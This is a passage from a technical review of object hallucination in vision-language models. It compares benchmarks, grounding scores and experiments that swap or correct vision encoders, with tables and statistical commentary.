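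In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions to measure both recognition and resistance to conflicting statements. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an unusual object, and edited a typical object out of each. To test recognition, they cropped the picture around the unusual object and counted how often a model denied that it was there. To test resistance, they left the picture unchanged and put a statement that contradicted the picture before the question, worded anywhere from "I suspect" to "I am certain". The resistance score combines denials of present objects with affirmations of absent ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

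| Model | Recognition | Resistance to misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 89.1 | 36.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |

These four models have nearly the same recognition score, but their resistance ranges from 8 to 85. Larger models were not always more resistant. In the InternVL2.5 family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.7 for resistance and the 38-billion-parameter model scored 58.9. Wang and colleagues conclude that better recognition does not necessarily protect a model from misleading text.

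The test has limits as evidence about captions. The recognition score counts only missed objects, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100. A false statement from a user also differs from a decoder's own expectation of the next word, since a model may agree with the user even when it has recognised the object. The four models differ in size, training and decoder as well as in vision.

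Replacing only the encoder would be a more direct test, especially if researchers separated the invented objects that are predictable from the text alone from those that are not. If a better encoder removed only the unpredictable objects, a captioner like B would still make most of its errors. If it also removed many of the predictable ones, weak vision would have caused errors that looked linguistic.

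## Whether grounding scores predict hallucination in current models

Researchers can score existing captioners, rather than replace their encoders, and check whether those with better scores hallucinate less. Rohrbach and colleagues did this in 2018 with five versions of one captioner. Newer studies use other grounding scores, which estimate how far a model's words rest on evidence in the image. Some flag individual words that a model probably invented, while others give each model a single number for ranking. A score that flags invented words well may still rank models badly, because a pattern among one model's words can reverse when models are compared.

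### How often current models invent objects

The hallucination rate depends heavily on the test. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) is deliberately hard because it uses pictures edited to remove an essential part of the scene or object. The ten leading models it tested could identify these parts in the original pictures. When shown the edited ones, none correctly answered "not visible" more than 75% of the time, and four did so less than half the time. Qwen 3.5 Flash and GLM 4.6V often described the missing parts as clearly visible. Ordinary photographs seldom lack something that the rest of the picture implies so strongly, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

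Questions about several pictures at once are also hard. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 64.4%, followed by GPT-5 at 63.1%. Both date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) reports error rates on single, unedited photographs for 21 open models, including several from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 families. Each question asks whether an object is present. In 80% of the questions, the object is absent even though the scene suggests it.

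| Source of photographs | Average model's error | Best model's error |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| OpenImages | 28.7% | 17.6% |
| Objects365 | 26.4% | 17.7% |

COCO may be easier because so many developers train on it. Some of the errors in the other two rows are probably labelling mistakes. Mohammad and Younis dropped 835 questions from a related benchmark after having Claude Opus 5.5 check those that almost every model got "wrong". In free captions, where a model has many chances to go wrong, the Qwen3-VL-8B captions in the CLOSE test contained about 0.6 invented objects per image.

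### Flagging single words

The simplest signal is the probability that the captioner gave to a word. Petryk, Whitehead and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, used it to choose between captions. The captioner, OFA, wrote 25 candidates per image. Starting with the most probable candidate, a program checked the confidence of every word for a COCO object and rejected the caption if any fell below a threshold. It kept the first caption that passed, or the original if none did.

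On about 20,000 COCO images, choosing captions by word confidence lowered the share with an invented object from 2.79% to 1.81%. A trained estimator, which also received the words after the object, lowered it to 1.74%. Choosing captions by how well the whole sentence matched the image lowered it only to 2.57% and reduced caption quality much more (CIDEr fell from 144.4 to 126.5, compared with 140.7 for word confidence). Some of the improvement may come from less informative captions. A caption that names no COCO object automatically counts as having no invented objects, and some of the published replacements are vaguer, such as "fruit" for "apples".

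Confidence combines the language prior with the image's contribution, so it can be high for a word that the image contradicts. Suppose the text alone gives "sink" a probability of 0.9, and the image lowers it to 0.7. In another caption, the text alone gives "unicycle" a probability of 0.001, and the image raises it to 0.3. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would accept the sink and reject the unicycle. The log ratio that measures image dependence would do the opposite, because it is −0.4 bits for the sink and +8.2 bits for the unicycle.

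In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) measured how much other signals add. They labelled the objects in captions from four older models, including LLaVA-1.5, and trained a small classifier to recognise the invented ones. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented object gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%. Word confidence alone reached 61% to 74%, depending on the model and the images. With all the signals, including the attention from each object word to the image, the classifier reached 85% to 92%.

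Some of this improvement comes from signals other than visual evidence. Fieback and colleagues ranked the signals' usefulness by how early a selection procedure picked them. On average, the number of times the caption mentioned the object ranked first, and attention to the image ranked second.

### Reliance on the video in sign-language translation

A sign-language translation system turns video into written sentences, and its language decoder can guess plausible words just as a captioner's can. In *Grounding or Guessing?*, Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested whether the words that depend least on the video are the most likely to be wrong. They used two data sets, one in German sign language and one in Chinese, and two translation systems. One learns from glosses, which are written labels for individual signs. The other connects video features directly to a language model,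 much as current captioners do with images.

For each word y_t, they compared the model's prediction under three conditions: with the right video, without video, and with a video of something else. The words written so far were the same each time. The main signal is

m_t = log p(y_t | right video) − log max{p(y_t | no video), p(y_t | other video)}.

The maximum makes this a stricter test than removing the video. Suppose "rain" has a probability of 0.6 with the right video, 0.2 without one and 0.5 with another weather forecast. The margin would be log 3, or 1.10 with natural logarithms, against no video, but only 0.18 against the other forecast, because that forecast makes "rain" almost as likely as the right video does.

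Hamidullah and colleagues combined this margin with related probability differences, the change in the decoder's internal state when the video is missing, and attention to the video. They fitted the weights to examples with known hallucination rates, so the combined score is partly a trained detector. A sentence's score is the average of the lowest 10% of its token values.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting sentences with at least one hallucinated word, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the correlation between reliance on the video and the share of hallucinated words in a sentence.

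| Data and system | Reliance on video | Confidence | Reliance plus text signals | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, glosses | 0.803 | 0.647 | 0.865 | −0.44 |
| German, glosses | 0.827 | 0.618 | 0.899 | −0.46 |
| Chinese, no glosses | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.963 | −0.68 |
| German, no glosses | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.940 | −0.62 |

Hallucination rose as reliance on the video fell in all four cases. With glosses, reliance detected hallucination much better than confidence did. Without glosses, confidence alone did slightly better, and adding reliance improved the result by only about 0.01. The extra runs without the right video therefore improved detection only slightly for systems built like current captioners. The confidence score comes from the run with the right video, so it already reflects some of the video's influence.

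"Hallucination" also has a wider meaning here than in captioning. The study adapts CHAIR by counting every content word missing from the reference translation as hallucinated, so a correct synonym counts as an error. By this measure, about half of all content words were hallucinated even with good video. The paper highlights a detection accuracy of 97% for Chinese without glosses. But nearly all the Chinese translations seem to have contained at least one hallucinated word, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have been about as accurate.

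An experiment with damaged video tests more directly whether better vision prevents errors. As Hamidullah and colleagues added noise to the features of the Chinese videos, the average share of hallucinated words rose steadily from 53% to 66%. Dropping 40% of the frames from the German videos raised it from 50% to 55%. Weaker visual input caused more hallucinated words. However, the reliance score hardly reflected this loss of input. In the Chinese test, it went from 0.41 to 0.36, then up to 0.39, and back to 0.36. The score ranked sentences better than it tracked a known loss of visual information.

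### From words to models

Hamidullah and colleagues also compare the two systems. The one trained without glosses relied less on the video and hallucinated more, and they attribute the extra hallucination to the weaker reliance on video. They support this with a short proof, which assumes that weak use of the video raises hallucination, that training without glosses weakens use of the video, and that such training affects hallucination in no other way. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the assumptions need testing. Comparing these two systems can't test them, because the systems also differ in architecture and in how they divide words into tokens.

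Claims about larger sets of models can be unclear about what they compare. Samin, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dominant Patches*, report that models hallucinate more when their internal activity is concentrated on a few parts of the image. They give a correlation of −0.65 "across seven models", with p < 0.001. If each model were one data point, the p-value would be about 0.11. The correlation was probably calculated from many images pooled over the seven models. If so, it mostly describes differences between images and provides little evidence about why one model hallucinates more than another.

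### VIGOR

*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) compares models by testing whether their attention falls on the right part of an image when they process a word. Its benchmark has 1,000 images and about 31,400 masks, which mark the pixels that show a particular object, colour, texture, action or relation. Some masks come from existing data sets. Software proposed the others, and a majority of a three-model panel had to approve each one. When people checked 500 of the panel's decisions, 83% of their ratings were favourable.

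GPT-5.4 wrote one caption per image that mentions everything the masks cover. Every model received the same image and caption, so differences in what models choose to describe could not affect the score. For each concept, the researchers averaged the attention from its word to each part of the image, over all layers and attention heads, and turned the result into a map. They then ranked the pixels from most to least attended and calculated average precision:

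AP = Σ [R(k) − R(k−1)] × P(k), summed over all ranks k.

P(k) is the share of the top k pixels that lie inside the mask, and R(k) is the share of the mask that those pixels cover. Suppose an image has ten pixels and a traffic light fills two of them. If those two rank first and fourth for attention, AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/4 = 0.75. A second measure, pointing accuracy, depends only on the top-ranked pixel, so this map would get a perfect score.

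Among 26 models, the highest AP was 31.2 out of 100 and the highest pointing accuracy was 38.7%. Random maps scored just under 6 on both. The attention was therefore much better than chance, but its peak usually fell outside the correct region.

For 16 of the models, Chen, Li and Peng compared AP with the average score on three hallucination benchmarks: POPE, HallusionBench, and CRPE, which tests relations between objects. Models with higher AP tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.31 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be fairly weak or very strong. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same family share data and training methods.

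Attention is also only indirect evidence of what a model uses because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model can attend to a region without using it. Other methods of tracing evidence can change the ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher than Qwen3-VL-2B with attention (28.4 versus 25.2) but lower with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method (11.8 versus 19.9).

The fixed captions also limit what AP can show about hallucination. All the words in them are meant to be true, so AP measures where attention falls for a correct word that someone else supplied, not what happens when the model is about to write a false one. In a check on eight models that wrote their own captions, the AP ranking stayed much the same, but it had little relation to how closely those captions matched GPT-5.4's or other reference text (r = 0.18). The researchers take this as a sign that grounding and caption quality are separate.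 But with only eight models, the interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.78, which is too wide to rule out a substantial correlation in either direction.

Chen, Li and Peng also tested three models that other researchers had trained further to locate objects, but this training raised AP by at most 0.2 points. If AP had risen substantially, they could have tested whether hallucination fell as a result, which would be stronger evidence than any correlation.

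### Shift-Reliance Alignment

Mohammad and Younis measure something closer to the error itself, which is how strongly misleading cues affect a model's answers. For the cue of scene context, they erased an object from each of 100 COCO pictures and left the things that usually accompany it, much as Shetty and colleagues did to test classifiers. They then asked whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. A model's reliance on context is

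R = P(yes | erased object) − P(yes | unrelated absent object).

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 for an erased keyboard and 0.05 for an elephant, its reliance for that picture is the difference, 0.35. The subtraction removes the part of the error that comes from the editing or from a general tendency to say yes. To test a second cue, text in the image, the name of an absent object was pasted onto the picture, with a correct label as the control.

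They then tested whether these scores predicted errors on other pictures. One test has 558 questions about unedited COCO photographs, each on an absent object that the scene suggests. DASH-B consists of web images that *DASH* selected because they lead models to report absent objects. SCAM has photographs of real objects with a handwritten sticker that names something else, such as a mug labelled "phone". For SCAM, the researchers measured how much the sticker increased false "yes" answers and used reliance on text as the predictor.

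The score was developed on 18 models. Predictions for nine others were fixed before those models answered any test questions. The table gives rank correlations with each model's errors. "Answer bias" is a model's average probability of saying yes when asked about unrelated absent objects.

| Test | Models | Reliance | Answer bias | Reliance, with answer bias held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO questions | 18 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
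| DASH-B | 30 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| DASH-B | 9 held out | 0.80 | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| SCAM | 30 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| SCAM | 9 held out | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The sticker result is the strongest. It holds for new models and real stickers, and answer bias explains little of it. The 95% interval for the nine held-out models is 0.58 to 1.00.

The evidence is much weaker on DASH-B, the test closest to ordinary object hallucination. The interval for the nine held-out models is 0.16 to 1.00, and the correlation disappears once answer bias is held fixed. Among these models, the tendency to answer yes predicted errors almost perfectly, and reliance seems to have predicted them mainly because it was correlated with that tendency. Mohammad and Younis warn that such adjusted correlations are fragile with so few models. Across all 30 models, reliance keeps a moderate correlation of 0.47.

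When a captioner wrongly infers an object from the rest of the scene, the error would tend to raise its image consistency, because image-only classifiers also infer objects from their surroundings. But the models most prone to such errors hallucinate more, which is the opposite of the 2018 pattern, in which models with higher image consistency hallucinated less.

Mohammad and Younis also used reliance to choose a model for a new set of pictures without running any candidate on them. They combined it with each model's ordinary error rate and an estimate of how often the cue would mislead. On new OpenImages and Objects365 pictures, the chosen model's error was 18.8%, against 30.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error rate. On COCO, contrary to their prediction, the method made almost no difference (6.4% against 6.6%).

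### Other explanations for the correlations

A grounding score could predict hallucination without measuring anything that prevents it. Newer and larger models may have both better attention maps and fewer invented objects simply because they are better at most things. If x is the grounding score, y the hallucination score and z general ability, the correlation that remains after adjusting for z is

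r(x, y | z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)] ÷ √{[1 − r(x, z)²] × [1 − r(y, z)²]}.

VIGOR's published correlation of 0.70 between AP and the hallucination benchmarks does not control for general ability. If general ability correlates at 0.8 with both, controlling for it would reduce the correlation to 0.17. If it correlates at 0.5 with both, the correlation would fall only to 0.60. The published figure is consistent with either case.

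| Possible confound | Chen, Li and Peng | Mohammad and Younis |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | No adjustment | No direct adjustment |
| Model family | No adjustment | Checked for the COCO questions |
| Tendency to say yes | No adjustment | Held fixed in all three tests |
| Same source of images | COCO supplies images on both sides | Yes for the COCO questions, no for DASH-B and SCAM |
| Same kind of task | No, captions against questions | Yes, yes-or-no questions on both sides |

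Model size affects VIGOR's scores unevenly. In the InternVL3.5 family, the 1-billion-parameter model has an AP of 15.0, while the five larger ones, from 2 to 38 billion, all score between 28.8 and 31.2. A few very small models that do badly at everything could therefore account for much of a correlation like this one. Repeating the analysis without the smallest models would be an easy way to check this.

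General ability is a less likely explanation for the results on reliance, because it should make models that do well on one kind of question about objects also do well on another. Mohammad and Younis ranked their 18 development models by errors on randomly chosen objects and by hallucination on objects suggested by the scene, and the two rankings were nearly unrelated (correlation −0.15). No single grounding score can therefore predict both rankings well.

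Model family explains little of the result on the COCO questions. The rank correlation stayed between 0.73 and 0.79 when any one family was left out, and it was 0.78 within families. However, the researchers designed the score on these same 18 models, so these results do not test whether it was fitted too closely to them.

The tendency to say yes was the most important confound on DASH-B. It is less of a threat to VIGOR because the models answer no questions while the researchers record their attention. A confound must affect both measures to produce the correlation, and the tendency to say yes has no obvious effect on where attention falls.

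The COCO result on reliance has a problem: the predictor and target are so similar that a high correlation between them is unsurprising. The predictor uses questions about an object that was erased from a COCO scene, and the target uses questions about an object that was never in the scene but would fit there. DASH-B and SCAM use different pictures, so they are better tests of whether the score generalises. But reliance on one cue is a poor guide to reliance on another. The rank correlation between reliance on scene context and reliance on pasted text that denies an object was −0.34, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.20. Reliance on text that denies an object also predicted sticker errors in the wrong direction (−0.50), although both cues are words in the image.

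The change from questions to free text matters most for captioning. Mohammad and Younis asked 40 models to name the object in SCAM's photographs in a word or two, and measured how much a pasted word misled them. Reliance measured with this naming task predicted the damage from the real stickers well, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But reliance measured with yes-or-no questions had no relation to reliance in the naming task (−0.02). The three benchmarks behind VIGOR's correlation don't score free captions either, so neither study shows that a grounding score can predict which models will invent the fewest objects in free captions.

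## Changing the vision encoder while keeping the language decoder

Existing captioners with better vision often also have larger decoders and newer training data, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. To isolate the encoder's effect, researchers connect different vision encoders to the same language decoder and train every combination in the same way. Any systematic difference in invented objects must then come from the encoder. The 2018 experiment used one encoder throughout, so it could not test this.

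A language decoder can't use the output of an unfamiliar vision encoder, so researchers who swap encoders have to train at least a new link between the two. They often train the decoder further as well, so its weights differ from one combination to the next. Any change in hallucination after a swap therefore reflects both the encoder and how well the training connected it to the decoder.

### Eight encoders, one decoder

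Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) were the first to swap encoders systematically, in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*. They connected each of eight encoders to a small version of the language model BERT and trained each combination on COCO captions. Two encoders were object detectors. The other six were versions of CLIP's image network, all trained on the same data. Three of these were convolutional networks, which produce a grid of features, and three were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide the image into square patches. ViT-B/32 is a base-sized transformer with 32-by-32-pixel patches, and ViT-L/14 is a large one with 14-by-14-pixel patches.

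The last column of the table is for NoCaps, whose images contain many objects that COCO's captions do not cover. Dai and colleagues calculated CHAIR on NoCaps using a list of 139 classes.

| Encoder | Type | Parameters | CIDEr, COCO | CHAIRs, COCO | CHAIRs, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD-RN101 | Detector | 45M | 110.6 | 15.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNeXt-152 | Detector | 60M | 115.9 | 12.9% | 41.1% |
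| RN50×4 | Grid | 83M | 107.6 | 19.1% | 49.9% |
| RN50×16 | Grid | 160M | 111.6 | 15.8% | 45.2% |
| RN50×64 | Grid | 401M | 115.8 | 13.2% | 36.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | Patches | 84M | 108.9 | 17.9% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patches | 82M | 111.8 | 14.7% | 42.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | Patches | 290M | 120.7 | 11.6% | 33.5% |

The cleanest comparison is between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which are about the same size. ViT-B/16 divides each image into four times as many patches, and the share of captions with an invented object fell from 17.9% to 14.7%. ViT-L/14, which is much larger and has slightly finer patches, reduced it to 11.6%. The ratio of CHAIRs to CHAIRi tends to fall when captions name fewer objects, but here it rose slightly from 1.74 to 1.81, so the captions did not improve by saying less. With 5,000 test images, these drops are well outside the margin of error, but Dai and colleagues report only one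 result per encoder, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Parameter count is a poor guide across designs, since ViT-B/16 did at least as well as RN50×16, which is twice its size. Dai and colleagues conclude that patches are the best visual input for avoiding hallucination, and they suspect that convolutional networks weaken the connections between parts of an object. They support this by comparing encoders with similar CIDEr scores, but the COCO differences between those encoders are small. ViT-B/16 and RN50×16 are 1.1 points apart, which is within the margin of error for the difference.

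The detectors did relatively worse on unfamiliar images. ResNeXt-152 was level with RN50×64 on COCO but 4.5 points behind it on NoCaps. A detector passes on only the regions it has picked out, so the decoder has little context for correcting a wrong detection. Dai and colleagues also froze the detectors while they trained the rest of the captioner. They mention no such restriction for CLIP, so the CLIP encoders probably adapted to the captioning task.

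### More training with the same encoder

Dai and colleagues then kept ViT-L/14 and changed the training. Before the usual training on COCO, they trained the captioner to write the short descriptions in Visual Genome, each of which covers one detail of a picture. On unfamiliar images, CHAIRs fell from 33.5% to 13.9%. This 19.6-point drop is larger than the 16.4-point gap between the best and worst of the eight encoders.

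Some of the improvement came from caution. After the extra training, captions for NoCaps named 0.24 fewer objects on average. In one example, the captioner had described a printer as a pair of scissors on a piece of paper, and now called it "a large black machine". The published rates limit how much this can explain. CHAIRi fell from 24.2% to 9.0%, so if a caption originally named m objects on average, the number of invented objects per caption fell by

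0.242m − 0.090(m − 0.24) = 0.152m + 0.02.

A faulty caption contains at least one invented object, so the later captions named at least 13.9 ÷ 9.0 = 1.54 objects on average and the earlier ones at least 1.78. Invented objects therefore fell by at least 0.29 per caption. If all these figures describe the same captions, omission explains at most about four fifths of the improvement, even if every omitted object would have been an invention.

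Captioning training on CC3M, three million web images paired with texts, had nearly the same effect on unfamiliar images (14.5%). CIDEr for those images rose from 59.8 to 92.1, which a captioner is unlikely to achieve by leaving things out. Training on the same pairs with CLIP's objective, which rewards matching whole texts to whole images, left CHAIRs at 33.8%. So the captioner benefited from training in writing about more kinds of objects, not just from more images.

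Some of this improvement may come from the CLIP encoder, if it was free to change during training. But CLIP had already learned from 400 million images, while a decoder trained only on COCO captions has had little chance to connect the features of a printer with the word "printer". That missing connection is a likely reason for the high rates in the last column of the table.

The benefit of a larger encoder may also shrink with more training. Dai and colleagues tested two versions of the captioner BLIP that differ mainly in the size of their vision encoders, both trained on 129 million image-text pairs. The smaller one invented an object in 8.9% of COCO captions and the larger one in 8.8%. On unfamiliar images, both did so in 10.5% of captions.

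### Better and worse vision in LLaVA

In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the vision of LLaVA-1.5-7B both better and worse, and tested the model on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects. They argue that researchers blame the language prior too much, and that many errors start with the visual features, especially when answers are short. The last column converts each accuracy into the number of wrong answers out of POPE's 9,000 questions.

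| Change | POPE accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP ViT-L/14) | 84.2% | 1,422 |
| Random noise added to the image | 73.9% | 2,349 |
| Image reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% | 2,241 |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 82.2% | 1,602 |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4% | 1,224 |

Every step down in visual quality lowered accuracy, and the stronger encoder raised it. Lower resolution leaves fewer pixels for each object. A fork that takes up 5% of a picture's width is about 17 pixels wide at LLaVA-1.5's usual 336 pixels, 11 at the original LLaVA's 224, and fewer than 6 at 112. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) had already listed low resolution among the causes of hallucination, and noted that developers accepted it because larger images require more computation.

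Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a stronger vision encoder, removed about 14% of the wrong answers. This is a better test of how much captioners can gain from better vision than adding noise or using small images. We learn little about that gain from degraded images, because any captioner would fail on a bad enough picture, even a captioner whose errors on normal images all came from the language prior. SigLIP also differs from CLIP in its training data and method, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one feature of the encoder.

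Accuracy also does not show that the model affirmed fewer absent objects. The precision and recall that Xu and colleagues report imply that the unchanged LLaVA affirmed about 1,010 absent objects and denied about 410 present ones. With the stronger encoder, it answered about 200 more questions correctly, and this whole gain could have come from denying fewer present objects. That is plausible because something similar happened in the same paper when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reduce hallucination. Its average accuracy rose from 87.4% to 89.8%. By the same calculation, the present objects it denied fell from about 1,000 to 670, but the absent objects it affirmed roughly doubled, from 130 to 260.

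Xu and colleagues offer two further arguments for a visual origin. First, they asked LLaVA ten questions about each of several COCO images. They then took 500 images with no wrong answers and 500 with at least one, and measured the cosine between each image's features and those of its reference caption. The average was 0.158 for the images with no wrong answers and −0.122 for the others. However, a crowded or blurred picture could both cause wrong answers and be hard to match to a caption. The comparison also uses the whole caption, not the object that LLaVA got wrong. It therefore shows that errors are more common for certain pictures, but doesn't identify which component made them.

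The second argument comes from Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning method, which pulls a text towards a matching image and pushes it away from a "negative", an example designed to represent a hallucination. In the main version, the negative is the same image with pixel changes too small to be obvious, chosen so that LLaVA gives the wrong answer. In the other, it is a false caption written by GPT-5.5. POPE accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.1% with the altered images, but only to 84.9% with the false captions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on visual negatives. But the altered images target the answers that POPE tests, while the false captions target no particular weakness of LLaVA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using visual negatives.

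The benefit was also much smaller in free descriptions. The main version of the method lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs from 50.8% to 49.4% and CHAIRi from 14.2% to 13.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to language priors having more influence on long texts. If they are right, a better encoder will help captions less than its effect on POPE suggests. They did not measure CHAIR after swapping encoders.

### Connecting the new encoder

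CLIP ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP-SO400M output vectors of different dimensions, so Xu and colleagues must have trained a new link to the language decoder for each replacement. They do not describe this training. If it was shorter than LLaVA's original training, the replacements were at a disadvantage. The results would then make the weaker encoder look worse than it is and underestimate the stronger encoder's gain.

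In 2024, Yufang Liu and colleagues built a test in which CLIP has to pick the one caption without hallucinations, and trained CLIP to do better at it. Its accuracy on the test rose from 10–20% to 80–90%. But when they connected the improved encoder to a language model and trained the whole system, POPE accuracy in one set-up fell from 85.4% to 81.2%. *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (Oh and Hwang, 2025) cites this result as a reason to doubt that the encoder is the main cause of hallucination.

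The extra training considerably shifted the outputs of both CLIP's image network and its text network, but the shifts in the image network bore no clear relation to whether CLIP had originally chosen correctly. Oh and Hwang suggest that the training made the text network better at telling captions apart. A captioner uses only the image network, so it may discard much of the improvement. In support of this, the original CLIP's accuracy on COCO images rose from 22.6% to 62.2% without any training when Oh and Hwang scored each noun separately and averaged these scores with the score for the whole sentence, so the original test had partly measured how CLIP compares long sentences with images rather than what its image network recognises.

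A captioner can also score higher than its encoder does alone. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP alone scored 83.3% on POPE's random questions, while LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored 91.3%. One reason may be that CLIP compresses the image into a single list of numbers to compare it with a text, while LLaVA receives separate features for each patch of the image. An encoder's own score can therefore overstate or understate how well a captioner that uses it will do.

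### Encoders that fail in different ways

So far "stronger" has meant larger, finer or more accurate, which assumes that encoders can be ranked on one scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this assumption with six encoders trained in very different ways. CLIP was trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 on images alone. SAM was trained to outline objects, and Vary to read text. ConvNeXt and EVA-02 are general-purpose encoders.

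Their benchmark, VHBench-10, contains about 10,000 pairs of captions. Each pair has an accurate caption and a false one, in which GPT-4o-mini introduced one of ten kinds of error. A model fails if it gives the false caption the higher probability. The table shows the failure rates for five of the ten kinds.

| Encoder | Absent object | Colour | Counting | Written text | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
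| CLIP | 2.0% | 4.4% | 7.3% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.2% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| EVA-02 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| SAM | 4.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 16.2% | 8.9% |
| Vary | 5.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

CLIP was the best of the six encoders at rejecting absent objects but the worst in six of the ten categories, including counting and relative position. DINOv2 was best on colour and second worst on written text. An encoder that reduces one kind of captioning error can therefore increase another.

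Some of the differences are uncertain. The error rates for partly hidden objects are consistent with a sample of 221 pairs, which would mean SAM made 4 errors and CLIP made 12. Wang and colleagues also describe the CLIP model as the original LLaVA, and its training may have differed from that of the other five models. In addition, the models in this test choose between two finished captions rather than writing their own.

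For POPE, Wang and colleagues trained all six encoders with the same decoder, the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They first trained the link and then the whole model. They report precision and recall, from which one can calculate the two kinds of error separately:

| Encoder | Accuracy | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
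| CLIP | 87.7% | 5.7% | 18.9% | 2.5 |
| DINOv2 | 87.7% | 7.3% | 17.4% | 2.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 86.6% | 8.7% | 18.1% | 2.3 |
| EVA-02 | 87.0% | 12.1% | 14.0% | 2.3 |
| SAM | 80.6% | 24.4% | 14.4% | 1.8 |
| Vary | 74.2% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 1.4 |

With the same decoder and training data, the rate at which models reported absent objects ranged from 6% to 39% across encoders. This is strong evidence that the encoder can affect that rate. The encoders rank in almost the same order in the "absent object" column of VHBench-10, where only DINOv2 and ConvNeXt swap places.

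The last column separates the ability to tell present objects from absent ones from a general tendency to say yes. It is a standard measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(share of present objects affirmed) − z(share of absent objects affirmed),

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that says yes more often to everything keeps roughly the same d′. ConvNeXt and EVA-02 have the same value to one decimal place, so the difference between their rates for absent objects (8.7% and 12.1%) comes mostly from a greater tendency to say yes with EVA-02. SAM and Vary have much lower values, so with these encoders the model really was worse at telling whether an object was there.

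SAM is excellent at finding the boundaries of objects, which makes its result surprising, but outlining a fork doesn't require knowing that it is called a fork. CLIP was trained to link images to words, which probably makes its features easier for a decoder to use. Strong visual processing in the everyday sense may then matter less than features that correspond closely to the names of things. SAM and Vary were also at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues resized every image to 336 by 336 pixels, and both encoders were designed for images about three times as wide.

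Wang and colleagues then combined the encoders in a system called VisionWeaver. It uses CLIP's summary of the whole image to calculate a weight W_i for each encoder and adds the weighted features Z_i to CLIP's own patch features I_P:

combined features = I_P + W_1 Z_1 + … + W_N Z_N.

VisionWeaver had the lowest error rate, alone or tied, in all ten categories of VHBench-10. On POPE, its error rates were 4.3% for absent objects and 16.7% for present ones, both lower than CLIP's. Most of this gain seems to come from using several encoders rather than from how their features are weighted, since simply adding the features of all six gave rates of 4.4% and 17.6%.

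### Correcting an encoder's output

Another way to improve the visual input is to keep the encoder and correct its features before they reach the decoder. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *SHIELD* to address three faults they attribute to CLIP-based encoders: the encoders give some patches far too much weight, tend to produce features of common objects whatever the picture shows, and can produce greatly distorted features when an image changes slightly.

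Huang and colleagues tested the second fault by giving LLaVA-1.5 an image of random noise and asking ten times whether it contained a given object. The model answered yes every time for a person, eight times for skis and never for a sink. When they replaced the encoder's output with random numbers, the model never answered yes for a person and did so once for skis. The two tests should have given similar results if the decoder's priors alone were responsible. The decoder may still be partly responsible, though, because features computed from a noise image probably resemble those of real images more than random numbers do, so it may have treated only the noise-image features as a picture.

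To correct the features, SHIELD first has the model write an ordinary caption. It then strengthens each visual token x according to how well it matches that caption, with a weight w between 0 and 1, and subtracts the encoder's average output for noise images:

corrected token = x + w × x − average token for noise.

A further step compares the decoder's predictions for the real image and a slightly altered version, then lowers the probability of words that the altered image makes more likely. With this step alone, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIRs of 46.4% on 500 COCO images. Strengthening the tokens lowered it to 40.4%, and also subtracting the noise features lowered it further to 36.6%. Neither reduction alone is clearly outside the margin of error for 500 captions, but the combined reduction is.

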